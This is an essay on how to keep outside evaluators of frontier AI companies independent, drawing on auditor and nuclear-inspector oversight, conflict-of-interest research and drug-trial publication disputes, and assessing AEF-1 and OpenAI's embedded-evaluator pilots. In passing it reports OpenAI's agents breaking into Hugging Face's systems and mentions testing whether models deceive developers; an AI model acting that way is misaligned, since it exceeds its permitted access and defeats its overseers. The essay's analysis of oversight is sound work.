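Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress kept this arrangement but changed who checks the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

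A levy on listed companies and brokers provides most of the PCAOB's income. The audit firms it inspects can't threaten to withdraw the money, and neither can a company that dislikes the treatment of its auditor. But the board can't set its own income. The SEC must approve both the budget and the levy each year. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), it also gives guidance before the board drafts its budget, comments on the draft and requires quarterly updates on spending. Federal budget rules also withhold 5.7% of the board's 2026 budget until the following year, though the money doesn't come from taxpayers.

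In January 2026 the SEC approved a $362 million budget for the PCAOB, 9.4% less than in 2025, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The levy fell from $375.9 million to $306 million, and the board expected to have 817 staff at the end of the year, down from 864 (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). SEC chairman Paul Atkins called budget oversight a "crucial check" on the board's power and said the levy "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

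He has a point, since someone needs to restrain a body that can charge companies whatever it likes. But officials now control the money, as they do with Britain's gambling levy, and the SEC could use that control to weaken inspections without changing the inspection rules.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs its own inspectors and stations them at nuclear plants. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* began as a trial in 1974. Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, and read the records of faults, and the agency publishes their findings every quarter. It still plans to keep at least two at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Plants bear much of the cost through fees to the agency, but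 they can't choose an inspector or cut the salary of one who reports a fault. (An embedded evaluator at an AI company has a similar view of the work but usually depends on terms the company has agreed to.)

A resident inspector sees the same engineers every day and may come to share their view of which problems are serious. To counter this, the NRC has traditionally limited a posting at one plant to seven years. Residents also inspect other plants "to enhance objectivity", according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector* page.

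Moving inspectors between plants is expensive. It also uproots their households and means they have to learn a different plant. Resident inspectors have a special salary scale and may get a retention payment of 15% of basic pay, which the agency renewed in February 2026, according to USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site. Staff who move to, from or between resident posts can receive a one-time payment of 15% to 50% of a year's pay, depending on the location. Without this money, inspectors would have more reason to stay where they are or to take a job with the plant.

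The NRC's commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner inspection system, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Together with changes to security inspections and other changes from 2025, it will cut standard inspection hours by 38%. The agency argues that plants have become safer since the present system began in 2000. Resident inspectors will also take over some work from visiting specialists, according to Commissioner Weaver's vote (2026). This gives more responsibility to the inspectors who know the plant best, but reduces visits by people who don't know the staff.

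Security drills, which test whether guards can stop an attack, will change more. The NRC has led them, but by 2028 plants will lead them and the agency will observe (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). A plant could then avoid the scenarios it expects to fail, unless the NRC insists on them. In September a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The inspectors remain as independent of the plants as before, but they will have less time to investigate for themselves.

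### Private schemes

The PCAOB and the NRC rely on laws that companies can't escape. A church or NGO that certifies companies can't compel them, but it can make similar arrangements a condition of using its label. Companies would pay into a common fund, the certifier would assign inspectors at random, and a second inspector would repeat a random fifth of the measurements. Based on Gujarat's figures, the repeats would cost about 5,200 rupees per audit, or 12% of the inspector's fee.

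A company that dislikes its result can still switch to a more lenient scheme, just as a driver can go to another garage. Any voluntary pool of AI companies' money would have the same weakness. A strict label will keep its members only if customers, investors or insurers refuse to accept the lenient one.

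## Conflict-of-interest rules and their gaps

An inspector who is assigned by lottery and paid from a common pool may still own shares in the plant, be married to its manager or hope to work there. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with such ties in four ways. Disclosure rules require people to declare a tie but let them carry on. Recusal rules remove them from decisions that the tie affects. Cooling-off periods make them wait before judging a company they worked for, or before working for one they judged, and bans forbid the tie altogether.

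| Rule | Ties it catches | Ties it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any tie that someone thinks to ask about, including a donor's shares | Ties that nobody asks about |
| Recusal | One person's shares, spouse or job offer | Ties that affect the whole organisation, such as a large donor |
| Cooling-off period | A recent employer, or a job taken soon after an assessment | Friendships, and shares kept from an old job |
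| Ban | Shares and gifts, which people can give up or refuse | Relatives and past jobs, which they can't |

US criminal law requires federal officials to stand aside from any matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. The law does not cover shares owned by a sister. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the body that oversees American auditors, also set a cooling-off period that bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

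### Disclosure and biased advice

Disclosure is the easiest of the four to adopt, and it is supposed to let readers correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some guessers, but not others, about the second arrangement.

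Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt free to do so because the guesser had been warned.

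These advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and disclosure worked better under some conditions in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to decline. An evaluator might likewise sell her shares to avoid listing them. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, as readers of a published report can, though those readers still have to guess how large the bias is.

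### Former and future employers

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, found that moving between the industry and the inspectorate made at most a modest difference to capture, the tendency of inspectors to favour the industry they oversee. Inspectors could identify with the industry, sympathise with a home's difficulties in meeting the standards, or be reluctant to get tough, but these attitudes did not reliably go together. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on inspectors' situation than on lasting attitudes they bring with them.

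These inspectors worked for the government and nursing homes could not choose them, so the finding may not hold for an evaluator who needs a company's invitation. It is still a reason not to ban former industry staff for life, since a critic would lose that expertise and might gain little.

The hope of a future job is more worrying. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But results from deHaan and colleagues (2015) mostly suggested that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers interested in private practice enforced the rules harder, to show their ability. An AI company might also want to hire the evaluator who found the most faults, but neither an evaluator discussing a job with the company nor her readers can be sure of that.

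### AEF-1 and METR's test

Until recently, AI evaluators published little about their ties. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025. Only three gave the evaluators' backgrounds, and only three gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The latter three were all developers' reports on their own models. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators covered selection and pay.

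The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it. Under AEF-1, the company that provides an AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

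SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, has explained how it applies these terms. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and states in them whether it was paid.

AEF-1 forbids control by the company under assessment but requires only disclosure for many other ties. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set stricter terms for embedded evaluators in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under these terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on the findings.

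Individual evaluators add their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally charges a market price for its work and recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, accepts no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

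METR also has a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This gives staff a way to judge whether they appear independent, and it can catch ties that aren't on any checklist. But METR applies the test to itself, and people who spend their days among AI researchers may think a tie is normal when it would worry most outsiders. METR could reduce this problem by asking a few outsiders to read what staff wrote down.

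In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research, applied METR's test to the evaluators themselves. He described how investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asked how readers would feel about similar ties between oil companies and the people assessing them.

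People involved in the Forum's work responded by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a critique of it, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with research on conflicts of interest in other fields, then sets out five gaps. Much of his case is that the checklist has no specific question about certain ties. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover those ties, but only if the evaluator recognises them as relevant.

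### Past jobs and job talks

One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, where authors must declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

One of his examples is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR. METR's early 2026 assessment of four companies, including OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his recent job at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the job affected his work, and Makkai and Braithwaite's results give little reason to presume that it did. But the checklist should have told readers about it. A one-year cooling-off period would have kept him off the OpenAI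 part of the assessment.

Consulting can create a different problem, because consultants may later evaluate work they contributed to. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI might persuade people too effectively, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. The subjects differ, so he may not have been checking his own work. If they had been the same, waiting a year would not have helped, because people remain reluctant to find fault with their own work.

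Bak-Coleman's example of job talks comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was still, accurately, "No". Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own published disclosures, which included a tie that the checklist question did not cover.

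Readers could do little with the information. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic might have raised this estimate to impress investors or lowered it to reassure people who feared the technology. Readers can't correct for any bias without knowing its direction. Recusal would have removed the doubt, and a federal official in the same position would normally have had to stand aside.

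### Money from a competitor

AEF-1 forbids the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa. The standard does require disclosure of any shares a competitor holds in the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has its stake or any say in how Goodfire is run. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment.

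The Forum's September letter comes closer to covering this case, because it opposes ownership by frontier AI companies, including competitors. But it does not make clear whether a small stake counts as ownership. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses the opposite situation, stating that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

Most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent leniency, but money from a company's competitor could make an evaluator too harsh. OpenAI presumably has its own reasons to avoid an evaluator that favours Anthropic. It might still accept one for its expertise, and readers would then need to know about the evaluator's financial interest in Anthropic to judge a harsh report.

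According to Bak-Coleman, the panels that write American heart specialists' treatment guidelines let doctors with ties to a company discuss a competing product but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator could adopt a similar compromise by letting people with ties to a competitor run tests but not help decide the conclusions.

### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company's co-founder who gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to evaluate the company. He argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch this. The law on federal officials doesn't cover a sister's shares either. The rules for auditors of listed American companies also cover a sister's job, so an auditor is not independent if his sister helps run the client's finances.

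Friendships are more common in a small field and harder to define. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standard for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

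METR deserves credit for publishing this, but "some staff" could mean two people or twenty. METR could report how many members of each assessment team live with, are related to or are close friends of someone at the company. Staufer and colleagues suggest combining and anonymising details of evaluators' backgrounds to protect their privacy, and the same method would work here.

### The next invitation

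An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this incentive. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, but it stood by its conclusions.

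METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected its work, so they are some of the best evidence for Bak-Coleman's argument, although a careful evaluator might leave out a weak, marginal claim about any company. METR also uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If companies stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less of this work.

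Recusal can't resolve this conflict, because everyone at the evaluator depends on the developer for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't easily restrict them when a finding looks bad. That protects the current review, but the developer could still deny access for the next one unless it had promised access for several reviews at once or a law required it.

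### Donors who own shares

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees does not cover investors. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He has warned about the dangers of AI for years and may well want METR to be tough, but METR's report on Anthropic should still disclose his ties to both organizations.

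Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors no longer profit personally, but the evaluator may still have a stake, because a charity that keeps its wealth in AI shares has less to give evaluators when the share price falls. A donor can remove this tie by selling the shares and giving cash. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that a few recurring sources provide much of evaluators' funding, so a ban on every donor with AI investments would be hard on them.

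### A checklist and its cost

An evaluator could close most of these gaps by adding the following rules to AEF-1:

- Staff declare all work for AI companies in the past four years. They do not assess a company within a year of working for it, and never assess their own earlier work.
- Anyone who starts job talks with a company reports them at once and leaves its assessment until the talks end. Nobody joins a company within a year of assessing it.
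- Nobody on the team, or in their household, owns shares in the company or a direct competitor.
- Staff declare close friends and other relatives at the company, and stand aside if those people ran the work under assessment.
- No competitor controls the evaluator, and the evaluator publishes the size of any competitor's stake and the rights attached to it.
- The company promises access and free tokens for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds.
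- The evaluator names every donor who gives more than 5% of its income, along with the donor's investments in AI companies.
- Someone outside the evaluator applies METR's test to the full list before publication.

The last four rules take little staff time, although a company may refuse to promise access. The first four take people away from the work. Suppose an evaluator has 24 technical staff, about as many as METR lists, and 12 of them (an invented number) have ties that call for recusal, three to each of four AI companies. If staff are recused only from assessing the company they have a tie to, each assessment loses three people. If ties to competitors count equally, each assessment loses all 12. Under the heart specialists' compromise, the three with ties to the company stay away, the nine with ties to its competitors help with the testing, and the 12 without ties decide on the conclusions.

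Smaller evaluators may not have 12 people without ties, and demand for evaluators is growing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the workforce as still young and notes that Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. The one-year bar on joining a company also makes evaluators less attractive employers for talented people who might want to work at an AI company later.

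An evaluator that can't apply all these rules should keep the ones on job talks and shares. Those rules affect few people at a time, and people can comply by ending the talks or selling the shares, but they can't undo a past job. The evaluator can relax the cooling-off period for a former company employee whose skills it can't replace, provided it publishes the exception and someone without ties to the company checks that person's work.

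## Access to the company and the right to publish

A company that gives an evaluator access decides which models, records and employees the evaluator sees. It can also insist on approving anything the evaluator publishes, even if it pays the evaluator nothing. An evaluator may readily accept such terms at the start, when nobody knows whether the findings will embarrass the company. Two disputes in medicine show how much harm the terms can do later.

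### Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the best-selling American thyroid drug, agreed to pay about $250,000 for a study comparing the drug with three cheaper versions. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, ran the study. By the end of 1990 she had found that the four drugs were equivalent, so patients could safely take a cheaper one. The British company Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, attacked her methods and complained to the university, whose investigation found only minor problems.

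The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it in January 1995. Boots then invoked a contract clause that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. The university's lawyers told Dong that they would not defend her if Boots sued, and she withdrew the paper. Meanwhile, scientists working for Boots published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion.

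*JAMA* published the study in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute and American regulators had pressured the drug's new owner. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save patients $356 million a year. The delay of more than six years could have cost them up to about $2 billion, though many would not have switched. The university had allowed the clause despite already having a policy against such clauses.

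Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need frequent transfusions. The Canadian drug maker Apotex began supporting her trials in 1993. One contract let Apotex keep the results secret until a year after the trial ended. In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disagreed with her interpretation, stopped the trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed the risk. She told the patients anyway and published her findings in 1998.

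The hospital gave Olivieri little support and for a time removed her as head of her programme, while the University of Toronto was discussing a large donation from Apotex. In 2001 an inquiry commissioned by Canada's association of university teachers found that she had acted properly. Other specialists thought she had overstated the drug's dangers, and regulators in Europe and the United States later approved it. Even if those specialists were right, patients in a trial should hear about a risk their own doctor has identified.

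Boots's clause had no time limit. Apotex's had one but made no exception for patients' safety, and Apotex could also end the trials at any time. A time limit alone would therefore have solved Dong's problem but not Olivieri's.

In September 2001 the editors of a dozen leading medical journals said they would refuse studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could block publication. The University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals also stopped accepting contracts that would prevent researchers from telling patients about risks. The editors had some power over drug companies because the companies want their trials in good journals. AI evaluators usually publish reports on their own websites, so there is no journal editor who could refuse a report over the terms of its contract.

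The disputes were unusual mainly because the researchers fought back. Gøtzsche and colleagues reported in 2006 that 40 of 44 plans for company-run trials approved in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995 limited the right to publish. In half of the 44, the company owned the data, had the right to approve the paper, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

### OpenAI's earlier contracts

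Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models that were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do serious damage while the company is still training it or using it internally. Its main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

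Evaluators who want to work at that earlier stage need the company's permission, and its terms can be strict. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contain a clause much like the one Dong signed. Evaluators had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. They also had to keep confidential the contract's terms and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model.

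OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, published reports after such a review. But a company and an evaluator may disagree about what is accurate, as Boots and Dong did. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these terms, because evaluators could not freely tell readers about them until it did.

The companies in METR's early 2026 risk assessment had narrower control over publication. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself, so the companies could withhold non-public facts without controlling the conclusion.

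### The September pledges and the open letter

The Hugging Face incident increased the pressure on companies to give outsiders access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days to investigate. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics said METR had too little time and access.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that efforts to prevent risks needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026). The company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and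 omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. These were public statements rather than contracts, and "employee-like" could mean the access given to a senior safety researcher or to a new salesperson.

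In its open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum set five conditions for embedded evaluations:

- Companies should rely on independent evaluators with full editorial control, the right to decide what a report says and when it appears.
- Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them report their disagreements with each other and with company staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak freely to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
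- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' sensitive data, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for evaluators that would benefit from better terms, so the letter is partly a bargaining position. The conditions would have prevented most of what happened to Dong, whose findings revealed no trade secrets and endangered nobody. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a redaction protects security, and a company that makes this decision could use the exception to remove almost anything.

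### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest published account. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the main terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire.

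| Term | The open letter's condition | The OpenAI pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected records; METR gets records and versions of the model from one large training run |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks |
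| Approval of staff | None | OpenAI approves each embedded member of Transluce's staff |
| Talks with employees | Candid and one to one | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
| Redaction | Limited in time and to listed reasons | OpenAI may ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
| Unreleased models | No special exception | Transluce may test them but may not publish the results |
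| Route to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go directly to the board's safety committee, which gets its full report |

A short visit makes every other restriction worse. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI takes two weeks to answer each request, and each request depends on what Transluce learned from the last one, only the first two answers will arrive in time to be useful. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to answer quickly. Transluce also expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final.

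OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. This freedom is useful, but it would be much less so if the main problem were in a different run.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to describe as outside criticism. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, so it evidently values its independence. Even so, Goodfire can help OpenAI without telling the public much about how well OpenAI manages risk.

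The agreement lets OpenAI screen and approve Transluce's staff on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable in itself, because a company has to keep spies out of its offices. But a company could also use these grounds to exclude an evaluator's toughest critic, so the evaluator should at least publish how many people the company rejected.

### What redactions hide

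OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence that supports it. Both Apollo and Transluce may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

An example shows why this right is valuable. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tests, four go badly for the company, and the company removes three of those four results as confidential. Readers of the published report see one bad result out of 17, or 6%, although the true share is 20%. If the report also states that the company removed three results, readers know that the true share is between 5% and 20%, and they can ask the company why it removed them.

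The ban on publishing results from unreleased models is more serious than ordinary redaction. Evaluators wanted to work inside companies largely because dangerous behaviour can appear before release. Transluce can investigate such behaviour in an internal model and inform the board's safety committee, but the public won't learn about it. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, a model stopped being confidential once the public could use it. The company could therefore keep a result secret for as long as it kept the model internal, whereas Apotex's clause expired a year after the trial.

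Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could help competitors copy it or hackers attack it. A fixed delay before publication would deal with most of the copying risk, and redaction could deal with the risk of attack. Under both measures, outside critics could still eventually report whether the model tried to deceive its developers.

The safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and Transluce describes it as independent. It will see the complete report, so OpenAI's executives can't keep a bad finding from it by calling the details confidential. But under Transluce's agreement, disputes go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to the company's executives and this committee, so nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a redaction.

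### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request only the records it knows about, so someone has to tell it about the others.

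OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, which may be true but doesn't answer the complaint about what Altman promised. The pilots' terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts in at least one respect, because evaluators can now openly describe the limits on their work. A pilot could reasonably start small, provided OpenAI says when evaluators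 will get the access it promised.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing office gossip as fact. But if an employee reports that a manager told her not to write down a safety concern, there may be no document to check, and OpenAI could keep her account out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

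### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan reported that the company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", allegedly by sharing some of it with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. According to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

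In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other oversight groups, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still working out its rules. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material about a joint safety effort with other companies. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

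Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away details that would help a hacker. The researchers have their reputations to defend. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, its other employees now have reason to avoid evaluators until they know exactly what they are allowed to share. The dismissed researchers said OpenAI's abrupt handling of the matter had already made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked the company to set out clear rules.

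The law offers employees little help. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the legal think tank LawAI, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who go to a private group. He thought this was probably right, and did not take a side on the dismissals. An embedded evaluator is usually a private group. The open letter's rule on retaliation would protect evaluators from the company, but it does not mention the employees who talk to them. An evaluator should therefore ask for a contract that protects those employees too.

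Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit evaluators' access. After OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The timing fits his suspicion, but OpenAI may also have found employee-like access harder to arrange than Altman had assumed.

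### Apollo's complaint

Before the pilot, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources or if companies paid little attention to their findings. Apollo went ahead with the pilot even though it considered the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

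In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this mischaracterised the "initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

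The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because OpenAI may plan to give Apollo more access later. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI's announcement had offered "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, along with relevant training data and monitoring systems. Words like "selected" and "relevant" let the company decide, after both sides have announced the deal, how much the evaluator sees. Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to check.

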